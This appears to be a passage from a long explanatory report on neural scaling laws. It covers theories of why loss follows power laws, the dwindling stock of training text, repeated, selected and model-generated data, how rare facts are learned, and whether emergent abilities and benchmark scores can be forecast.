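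Mathematicians have proved the frequency account for a few simple systems, including an associative memory and a set of artificial puzzles. Large language models differ greatly from these systems, so for them the account is plausible but unproven.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

Two studies from 2026 found similar curves even when the data contained no power law. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next point in random walks along the links of a network. The network had 8,192 points joined at random by about 53,000 links. All points appeared about equally often, yet the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. The power law fit far better than an exponential.

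The result is weaker evidence against the frequency account than it first appears. The model had to estimate probabilities, as with the biased coin, and a simple table of counts would do this with an exponent of 1. An exponent of 0.75 is closer to 1 than to the exponents of the very shallow curves that earlier researchers reported for text.

Barkeshli and colleagues then replaced real text with simpler text in stages, first from smaller and smaller language models and finally from word-pair frequencies alone. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout. If grammar and long-range meaning determined the exponent, removing them should have changed it. But text generated from word pairs still has common and rare words, so after this test, unequal word frequency is a more plausible explanation for the exponent than long-range structure is.

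Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, trace the power law to the training process. Their argument concerns the softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A transformer uses one softmax to choose the next token and many more, in its attention layers, to choose which earlier tokens to draw on. The scores have to be large to make a choice nearly certain, and training enlarges them gradually.

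Let S be the typical size of the scores. Once S is large, most of the remaining loss comes from near-ties between the top two candidates, and the share of cases close enough to matter shrinks as 1/S. So the loss is proportional to 1/S. Training changes S at a rate set by the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/S², so S grows more slowly as it gets larger. The time needed to reach a given S therefore grows as S³. Doubling the scores halves the remaining loss and takes eight times as much training.

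Developers usually train on each token once, so eight times as much training also means eight times as much text. The softmax argument therefore gives exactly the same curve as the frequency argument with a = 0.5, even though the first is about the arithmetic of training and the second is about rare facts. Novikov points out more generally that several unrelated mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, and that it is practically impossible to tell the mechanisms apart by measurement.

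Besides the shape of the loss curve, Liu and colleagues checked the scores inside Pythia, a family of openly published language models. The scores in some attention layers grew roughly as the cube root of training time, as the theory requires, but those in the final softmax did not. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates, but not that it accounts for most of the loss. The mechanism also can't explain by itself why Hestness and colleagues found much steeper curves for photographs than for text. Training time may have limited some experiments, and the supply of distinct examples may have limited others.

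What to buy depends on the bottleneck. If it is rare facts, only text that contains them will help, but if it is slow-growing scores, a better training method might get the same improvement from fewer tokens.

### When more data raises the error

More data can also make a model worse for a while. This is called sample-wise double descent, and the better-known form of double descent concerns model size. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, illustrate the model-size form by fitting a curve to noisy points with more and more adjustable terms. The error on new points falls, rises to a peak where the number of terms equals the number of points, and then falls again. Adding data to a fixed model crosses the same peak from the other side, starting with more terms than points.

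The table gives the average error in a standard textbook case with invented numbers. A model with 100 parameters has to learn from noisy examples how an output depends on 100 unrelated inputs. A model that ignored the inputs would have an error of 1.00.

| Training examples | Error with no penalty | Error with a well-chosen penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 2.78 | 0.35 |
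| 200 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With 50 examples, many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly, and ordinary training finds the one with the smallest values, which is fairly harmless. Near 100 examples, only about one setting fits, and it has to reproduce the noise as well as the real relation. This usually takes very large parameter values, so predictions for new inputs are very inaccurate. With 400 examples, no setting fits all of them, and the noise largely averages out.

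In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported the same behaviour in modern neural networks, including cases in which more training examples raised the test error. The last column of the table shows the remedy, regularization, which here means penalizing large parameter values during training. Nakkiran and other colleagues later proved that, for certain linear models, the average error falls steadily as data grow if the best penalty is used. Their experiments showed that such a penalty can also reduce or remove the peak in neural networks.

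This is expected because a learner that made the best possible use of its data could always ignore the extra examples, so a rise in average error points to a fault in the training method. The risk is also small for a language model trained in a single pass through fresh text, which has little chance to fit the noise exactly because it sees each token only once. Chinchilla also had about 20 training tokens per parameter. Double descent is therefore a weak objection to Hinton's claim about large models, though it does show that more data is not guaranteed to help every learner.

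### How far theory supports a forecast

Theory would help forecasters most if it could predict the scaling exponent before anyone trained the models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) have come closest to doing this for text, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They propose that more data helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back in the text.

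The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them as n^(−b). In a sample of D tokens, chance produces false correlations of about 1/√D, so a model can learn only from distances at which the real correlation is larger. The usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2b)). Knowing the previous n tokens reduces uncertainty about the next one, and the uncertainty that a longer context could still remove shrinks as n^(−g). Setting n to the usable distance shows that the reducible loss falls as D^(−g/(2b)).

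For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT models, the measured values b = 0.88 and g = 0.325 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should therefore extend the usable distance 3.7-fold and cut the reducible loss by 35 percent. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Models trained from scratch matched both predictions within the margins of error over most of the range tested.

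This is an advance because the theory has no constant to fit to the learning curve. It isn't wholly independent of training, since the team had to train models to estimate g, but several different designs gave nearly the same value. The usable distance in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. In the Wikipedia articles, the correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the exponent could change once a model had enough data to use correlations beyond that distance.

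The predictions are also hard to reconcile with the exponent of about 0.5 that Barkeshli and colleagues measured on web text. Part of the gap may come from how the two groups treat irreducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues plot the loss itself, while Barkeshli and colleagues first fit a term for the irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting this term can make an exponent appear less than half its actual size.

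In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) ask why loss follows a power law and what sets the exponent, and answer, "We still do not know." They cite Cagnetta's work as progress, but conclude that no framework can yet reliably predict exponents across realistic settings. Michaud, who proposed the account based on quanta, is one of the paper's fourteen authors. Lavie and colleagues add that exponents can change with how researchers prepare the data, and that the power-law form may be partly an artefact of restrictive fits.

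A law can be useful before anyone explains it. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to those of Kepler and Hooke, which scientists found by measurement and explained later. Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the load, is reliable until the spring is overloaded, but it doesn't predict when that will happen. Scaling laws don't predict where they will stop holding either, and the rival theories disagree about where that is. If the curve is due to rare items, it should continue for as long as new text brings unfamiliar ones. If it is due to the usable distance, it should flatten when a model draws on all the text it can take in at once. If it is due to the growth of scores, the loss should fall faster than the power law once the scores are large enough.

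A forecaster who extends the curve for ordinary text by another factor of ten relies mostly on the regularity of past measurements, with some support from theory for the curve's general shape. That support weakens with every further factor of ten. For a new kind of data, such as video or recordings of robots at work, the forecaster has no exponent until someone trains a series of models and measures it.

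## Experiments with scarce, repeated, selected and synthetic data

The learning curves for text describe cases where developers can always find more of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. At those rates, there would be about 16% more text and about 1,000 times as much compute after five years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown even faster, at about fivefold a year since 2020.

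The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because under the Chinchilla rule a developer with 1,000 times the compute needs only about 32 times as much text. But new writing would supply very little of the additional text, so nearly all of it would have to come from existing text that developers have not yet used.

### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the supply also comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that language model training would use up high-quality text by 2024. Their revised version (2024) moved the median date to 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. They raised their estimate of good text about fivefold after learning that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers do, and another two- to fivefold after learning that models can usefully train on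 the same text several times.

| Stock of text | Median estimate, trillions of tokens | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| All web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| The whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Usable public text, counting repeated passes | 300 | 100 to 1,000 |

To get the second row, the team estimated that Google indexes about 250 billion pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each, at about four bytes per token. They judged that developers could train on only 10 to 40 percent of this text without harming the model, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens. Counting repeated passes over this text brings the total to about 300 trillion.

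The growth rate is harder to estimate. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, while the number of internet users rises by 2 to 4 percent a year. The team estimated that the amount of text grows by 0 to 10 percent a year. The exact figure hardly affects the date, because training sets have grown much faster, at 2.4-fold a year in the team's data and 3.7-fold in a longer list from Epoch AI.

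According to that list, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion a year later. The list also gives 150 trillion for an OpenAI model released in August 2025, but only 23 trillion for a smaller OpenAI model released the same day, so the larger figure is doubtful. Many leading developers don't publish their token counts, but *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for a model with 400 billion parameters.

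Qwen3's training set was about 120 times as large as the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 five years earlier. Another 120-fold increase in the five years after Qwen3 would take about 4,300 trillion tokens, more than the estimated total for the whole web, including private messages. So if Hinton's rule is about the amount of human text in training, it can't hold over that period. It could still hold for what models learn if developers can make up for the missing text well enough.

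### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to make up for missing text is to train on the same text more than once. Most developers of large language models had avoided this, and some researchers advised against it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same data. In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters for equally long, one on a single pass over 178 billion tokens and the other on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's held-out loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

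To describe the declining value of repetition, the team replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant they estimated at about 15. The table applies the formula to a corpus of 1 trillion unique tokens.

| Passes | Tokens read | Equivalent fresh tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
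|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 trillion | 1.97 trillion | 0.97 |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.72 trillion | 0.91 |
| 8 | 8 trillion | 6.59 trillion | 0.80 |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 0.63 |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 0.36 |
| No limit | No limit | 16 trillion | 0 |

Four passes over a corpus are therefore worth nearly as much as one pass over four times as much text. After about 16 passes, further passes add little, and no number of them can make the corpus worth more than 16 times its size. But the formula overestimates the value of many passes, because it implies that extra passes never do harm. Some of the team's models got worse partway through training, including those that made 44 passes. Kim and colleagues point out that the team excluded most such runs when fitting the formula.

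Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For each model size, they trained models for a single pass on different amounts of fresh text to get a curve of loss against amount of text. They then trained a model on repeated text and used the curve to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss. If a model trained twice on 1 billion tokens reaches the same loss as one trained on 1.9 billion fresh tokens, the 1 billion repeated tokens were worth 0.9 billion fresh ones, or 0.9 each.

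In models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, a second pass over the data was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. The value fell with each further pass, and fell fastest when the model had read few tokens for its size. After eight passes, repeated tokens were still worth about 0.65 fresh tokens each at a total of 300 tokens per parameter, but at 5 tokens per parameter their value was zero or negative.

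Chai and Xiong summarise this with the number of passes at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D is the total number of tokens read, counting repeats each time, and N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, 20^0.24 is about 2.05, so the half-value point comes at about 5.5 passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, 300^0.24 is about 3.9, so it comes at about 10.6 passes. The measured values were a little lower, at four to five passes for the first ratio and about ten for the second. Muennighoff's formula puts the same point at about 25 passes.

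Part of the gap comes from the form of Muennighoff's formula, in which training on repeated text can never give a worse model than a single pass. But about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check did give a worse one. Chai and Xiong also used much smaller models and trained them without the penalties on large parameter values that help prevent memorisation. So the half-value points of five to ten passes may be too pessimistic for a well-run commercial model. Both teams agree that a few passes do little harm.

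### Why larger models tolerate fewer passes

Every extra pass over the same text is another chance to memorise it, and every extra parameter is more room to do it in. Chai and Xiong found that a single quantity captures both effects:

z = (extra passes) × (parameters) / (unique tokens)

The extra loss from using repeated instead of fresh text grew almost in proportion to z. With a corpus of 1 billion tokens and four passes, three of them extra, z is 3 × 0.127, or about 0.4, for a model with 127 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, z is 3 × 2, or 6, which is about 16 times as much.

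Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on such a corpus. The 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and the 2-billion-parameter model after fewer than four. The larger models also got worse faster after passing their best points.

Their half-value formula gives a similar result. On a fixed corpus, the total number of tokens read is the corpus size times the number of passes. Substituting this into the formula puts the half-value point at about 3.7 × (U/N)^0.32 passes, so a model ten times as large reaches it after about half as many passes.

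But when the team enlarged the corpus along with the model, the best number of passes on web text stayed at about four for all seven model sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. This reconciles earlier studies that seemed to conflict. Fuzhao Xue and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that repetition harms larger models more, had kept the corpus fixed. Developers who have run out of text also have a fixed corpus, so they can usefully repeat it fewer times as more compute lets them train larger models.

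Training on each portion of the corpus several times in a row raised the loss far more than making repeated passes through the whole corpus. The best number of passes was about three for computer code, which is more repetitive than prose, and about four for web text.

### Getting more out of a small corpus

In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a fixed corpus eventually put a hard limit on how much more compute could improve a model. With half a billion unique tokens, their fitted formula predicts that loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the data, and beyond that point, using more compute for a larger model or more passes makes the result worse. Kim and colleagues initially found the same kind of limit, then moved it by changing how they trained.

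Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it memorised more. The remedy was a stronger penalty on large parameter values, which is also the remedy for double descent in statistical theory. Language-model developers usually apply this penalty as weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual amount. With it, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

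They then trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with different random starting values and a different order of text, and averaged their predictions. Each model in such a group, called an ensemble, picks up somewhat different patterns, and averaging combines these patterns while cancelling some of the memorised noise. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

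The team expressed the gains as the amount of text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. The ordinary method already used the best model size and number of passes.

| Method at 200 million tokens | Best system trained | Estimated limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 2.09 times the data | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble with strong weight decay | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

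The widely quoted figure of 5.17 is therefore an extrapolation. To get it, the team fitted one curve to results from ensembles of up to five models and extended it to infinitely many, then fitted a second curve to those extended results and extended it to infinitely large models. The largest ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the ordinary method given 750 million tokens, or 3.75 times as much data. That is still a large saving in data, but the ensemble used 7 billion parameters for 200 million tokens, about 700 times the number given by Chinchilla's ratio.

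An ensemble also takes more compute to run than a single model, since every member has to process every question. Kim and colleagues avoided much of this extra compute by having an ensemble of eight models write text, then training one small model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement in loss.

They repeated the main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the ensemble method's estimated saving stayed above fivefold. Their fitted curves suggest that the saving would continue at larger scales. But Qwen3's training set was more than 20,000 times as large as their largest corpus, which is too far to extrapolate from results at four data sizes. Commercial models are also much smaller relative to their training text, so protection against memorisation would help them less.

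In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained each model on a second copy of the text, in which a special symbol replaced some of the words at random. The model still had to predict what came next, but it could no longer rely on recognising the exact wording. At 200 million to 400 million tokens, adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The largest model's score on a test of yes-or-no questions rose from 45 to 55 percent, but guessing would get 50 percent.

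The team's second result concerns forecasting. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss from having too little text is the same whatever the size of the model. In Xu's experiments this loss grew with model size, because a small model can't use much extra text anyway. They proposed a formula in which the two interact:

L = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

More text hardly helps a small model, because the first term in the brackets dominates, while more parameters hardly help a large one, because the second term does. The constant ρ sets how sharp the transition between the two terms is. The team derived the formula from the theory that networks learn skills in order of frequency. After fitting it to runs with 100 million to 300 million tokens, they predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for a Chinchilla-type formula.

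That is an impressive prediction over a short distance. But the same fit puts the irreducible loss at about 0.3, while Kim and colleagues' fits put it at about 1.9 for text from the same source. Small experiments like these can show which methods save data, but they are almost no help in predicting the loss after trillions of tokens.

### Choosing better text

Data selection could in principle improve on the power law. In the frequency account of learning, progress slows because most new text repeats what the model has already learned. A model trained only on unfamiliar passages would need far less text. Ben Sorscher and colleagues made a mathematical version of this argument in 2022, showing that error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the examples were ranked well enough. They also found faster-than-power-law improvement in experiments with image networks.

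Ranking pages is difficult because nobody knows in advance which ones will teach a model something new. Villalobos and colleagues consider the gains from selection modest for language models. One method they cite helped less than tripling the amount of text would have, and another helped about as much as adding 20 percent more text.

Removing bad text is easier than finding the best, and it matters a great deal for raw web pages. Max Marion and colleagues used standard filters to reduce a part of Common Crawl to 20 percent of its size, then used a model's prediction errors to discard half of what was left. Models trained on the final 10 percent did best. Based on the same experiments, Villalobos and colleagues saw no benefit in adding the rejected text over repeating the best tenth. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly with noisy collections and did little for text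 that was already clean.

In their experiments, mixing Python code into the training text could help as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that involved only ordinary language. Some of what a model learns from one kind of data evidently carries over to another.

The token count is therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a training set. A developer can improve a set by deleting most of it, and two sets of 15 trillion tokens may differ so much in value that a few years of growth in the web could not make up the difference.

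### Text written by models

Models could easily write enough text to fill the gap. OpenAI's systems alone reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. This text would help only if a model can learn something from text that another model wrote.

In a 2024 *Nature* study, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on human text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The later models produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, a failure known as model collapse.

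Sampling alone can start the process. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can later models, each trained only on the previous one's output. Rare facts disappear first, and in the frequency account these are the facts a developer hopes a model will learn from more text.

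In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse depends on discarding the human text. To see why, suppose each generation estimates an average from a fixed number of samples drawn from the previous generation's estimate, and each new set of samples adds an error with variance v.

- If every generation uses only the newest samples, the errors add up. After 100 generations the variance is 100v.
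- If every generation adds the new samples to all the earlier ones, the samples of generation k make up only 1/k of the pool and contribute v/k². The total is v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.65v.

The group proved a bound of this kind for linear models and found in experiments that accumulating data also prevented collapse in neural networks. Since developers have no reason to delete their human text, the worst form of the problem seems avoidable. But generated data can do harm without causing collapse. In the example, the original samples alone give a variance of v, so adding the generated ones still makes the estimate slightly worse.

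Generated text can still help when a model has not learned everything it could from the original text. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it write new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the original and generated text together. The second model clearly outperformed the first, and the gain was larger when an ensemble wrote the new text. The process added no new facts about the world, so the improvement must have come from better use of the human text. Xu and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, by Kim and others, in which a model rephrased whole documents. Held-out loss on web text kept falling as the number of rephrased versions grew.

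Generated text can also add new information if something outside the model checks it. In mathematics, programming and games, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can discard the wrong ones. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated ones. Reinforcement learning on scored attempts also relies on automatic checking. There is usually no such program for history, law or ordinary conversation, and in 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear whether the success would extend to other fields.

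### Whether more data still means more text

When DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022, more data meant more text, and there was plenty left. Developers can still collect more, but the Chinchilla formula suggests that it will lower the loss only slightly. Going from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens to the full effective stock of 300 trillion would lower it by about 0.03 with the 2022 constants and about 0.01 with the 2024 re-fit. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the original experiments. The frequency account also implies that a model could learn a lot of rare knowledge even if its average loss fell only slightly.

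Other sources of human data would do little to relieve the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that using private messages and closed social media would postpone it by about a year and a half, but would do great harm to privacy. The stocks of images and video are too small to prevent it. Even hiring 10 million people to write for eight hours every day would yield only about 70 trillion words a year.

So developers increasingly have to use compute to make up for a shortage of new text, by repeating text, training several models on it, rephrasing it or generating problems that a program can check. The experiments give good reason to think that this works. The data claim therefore holds if "more data" includes these substitutes, but not if it means that human text will keep growing as it did. Repetition also becomes less useful, since a second pass is almost as good as new text but a twentieth adds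 very little.

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that after the stock of text runs out, developers could keep improving models by enlarging them, up to a level that would otherwise have taken about 100 times the compute. Gains from enlarging models would then level off. If compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. With a median exhaustion date of 2028, a shortage of text is therefore unlikely to decide whether Hinton's original five-year projection holds, but it would matter a great deal for the same projection made in 2028.

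## Tests of what is learned: from lower loss to knowledge and skills

Held-out loss is an average over tokens, so the same drop in loss can come from very different changes in the model's predictions. Under the 2022 Chinchilla constants, going from 3 trillion to 30 trillion training tokens lowers the loss by about 0.06. That drop could come from every correct token becoming about 6 percent more probable, which few users would notice. It could also come from one correct token in 40 rising from 5 percent to 60 percent probability while the other 39 stay the same. If those tokens were names, dates and steps in calculations, users would say that the model had learned a great deal.

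Researchers therefore have to check which questions and tasks a model can handle only after reading more text.

### How often a fact has to appear

Factual questions are a convenient test because researchers can count how often the answer occurs in the training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for several large text collections in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. They then asked models trained on the same collections thousands of such questions, without letting the models look anything up.

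The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the team tested people on them too. Annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia page were most accurate on the rarest facts, whereas the models did worse on rarer facts. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that originally had few, because the first model had mostly got them wrong too. This is strong evidence that the documents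 caused the learning, even though the document counts were rough. In a hand check, only about 60 percent of the counted documents contained anything useful for the question.

The result supports the claim about data but also shows how slowly rare knowledge accumulates. With five times as much text of the same kind, each fact would appear in about five times as many documents, which would raise accuracy by about 7 percentage points at BLOOM's rate. A different source of text would not help much either, because the five collections the team compared covered much the same facts. The result also fits the theory that networks learn common items first and rare ones later.

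Larger models did better at every level of frequency, but the team estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example, a thousand times fewer. Both figures are thousands of times larger than the largest model tested, so the estimate mainly shows that increasing size alone was impractical. Letting a model read three paragraphs found by a search program worked much better. A product can therefore improve on rare facts without its model having learned them. In a more recent review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that scaling has raised average performance but failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge persist.

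Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how much a model can store by training models on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, most of them chosen at random. Because the researchers had made up the facts, they knew exactly how much information the text contained. One person's attributes come to about 47 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

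Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the details of roughly 4 million people. With 100 presentations, the standard design stored only 1 bit per parameter. One pass through a large web archive might present the capital of the United States a million times, so the number of presentations can far exceed the number of passes through the text.

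Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more facts than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. So when large commercial models fail to learn rare facts, it is probably mainly because the training text seldom repeats them, rather than because the models lack capacity.

Extra text can also reduce what a model learns. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training tokens useless filler, the models stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. With 1,000 appearances, the filler reduced storage by a factor of only 1.3. In the 100-appearance case, starting every useful passage with a special token, similar to a website's name, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. The simple theory in which no sample does harm is therefore too optimistic, and a developer who adds poor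 text may make the model know less. The exact numbers may not apply to real text, because the experiment used made-up facts, such as birth dates, that had to be memorised, while one fact in real text often helps a reader to work out another.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

Factual accuracy rises gradually, but some skills seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

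In one test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters scored about as well as random guessing, while some with 70 billion to 280 billion scored far better.

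A lack of improvement as models grow could mislead even their developers. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the network's design or its training task might be the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of network. The 540-billion-parameter version of Google's later model PaLM, which was much larger than GPT-3 but had the same basic design, scored clearly above chance.

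These jumps are only indirect evidence about training data. Wei and colleagues plotted scores against compute and model size, because many developers had trained every model in a family on the same number of examples.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. They replotted the results with continuous measures, which register small improvements, and found mostly smooth curves, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

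A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, a mistake in any step makes the answer wrong, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves 0.90²⁰, or about 12 percent, of the problems. At 99 percent per step it solves about 82 percent, so a nine-point gain in accuracy per step raises the share of problems solved by about 70 points.

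The table applies the same arithmetic, with invented numbers, to a model whose error per step follows an exact power law, halving with every tenfold increase in training compute.

| Training compute | Steps done correctly | 20-step problems solved | 100-step problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
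| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 98.8% | 78% | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 88% | 53% |

A researcher who tested the first two models on 100 problems of 20 steps would probably see scores of zero and one. The next three models would seem to have acquired a new ability, although their performance on individual steps had not changed in any unusual way.

This explains jumps in arithmetic, long word problems and other tasks where a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Wei and colleagues had already suggested this explanation. On six tasks, they found that small models assigned more and more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred in tasks where the model only had to choose from a list. The calculation also takes the accuracy of each step as given, so it can't explain a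 sudden improvement in the steps themselves.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested whether jumps in performance remain when the scoring changes. They gave models MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, at many points during training. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability of the correct choice and the squared error of all the predicted probabilities, both of which change continuously. All three measures improved markedly only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

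Chance is another source of jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starting values. On some tasks, the runs split into a group that learned the skill and a group that failed, and the share that learned it rose gradually with model size. The split also appeared in continuous measures of loss.

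Suppose a successful run scores 85 percent and a failed run scores 25 percent, and the chance of success is 10 percent for a small model, 50 percent for a medium one and 90 percent for a large one. The average score rises steadily with size, from 31 to 55 to 79 percent. A developer who can afford only one run at each size can't observe this average, and will probably see a jump from 25 to 85 percent between one size and the next.

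*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to a change inside the network. In models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starts, skills appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier words to use for a task. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so it is uncertain how often this happens in large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, concludes that scoring explains some but not all reported jumps.

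The argument about scoring also matters less to users than to theorists. A program with 19 of 20 steps right is useless to someone who needs it to work, so all-or-nothing scoring often measures what users care about. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task.

### Predicting scores from smaller models

If smooth progress underlies a jump in scores, a developer may be able to measure that progress in small models and use it to forecast a large model's score. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a subset of programming problems this way, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

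Meta used a two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how it works. Researchers first predict how much probability a model will assign to the correct answers, then convert this into a benchmark score. Meta reported that its forecast of the largest Llama 3 model's score on a set of science questions was only slightly too low. Both are successes, but each company was reporting on its own model and had picked the test.

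Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how typical such successes are. They checked whether scores improved along a simple curve as loss fell on 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had trained models of different sizes on several text collections. Scores followed such a curve on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated too much to forecast, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

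The 61 percent of tasks classed as irregular can include some on which models improved. Lourie and colleagues classed a sudden rise as irregular even if it followed an S-shaped curve, because such a curve is hard to extend from its flat beginning. Their data also came from existing experiments with fairly small models, which would still be guessing on some of the harder tasks.

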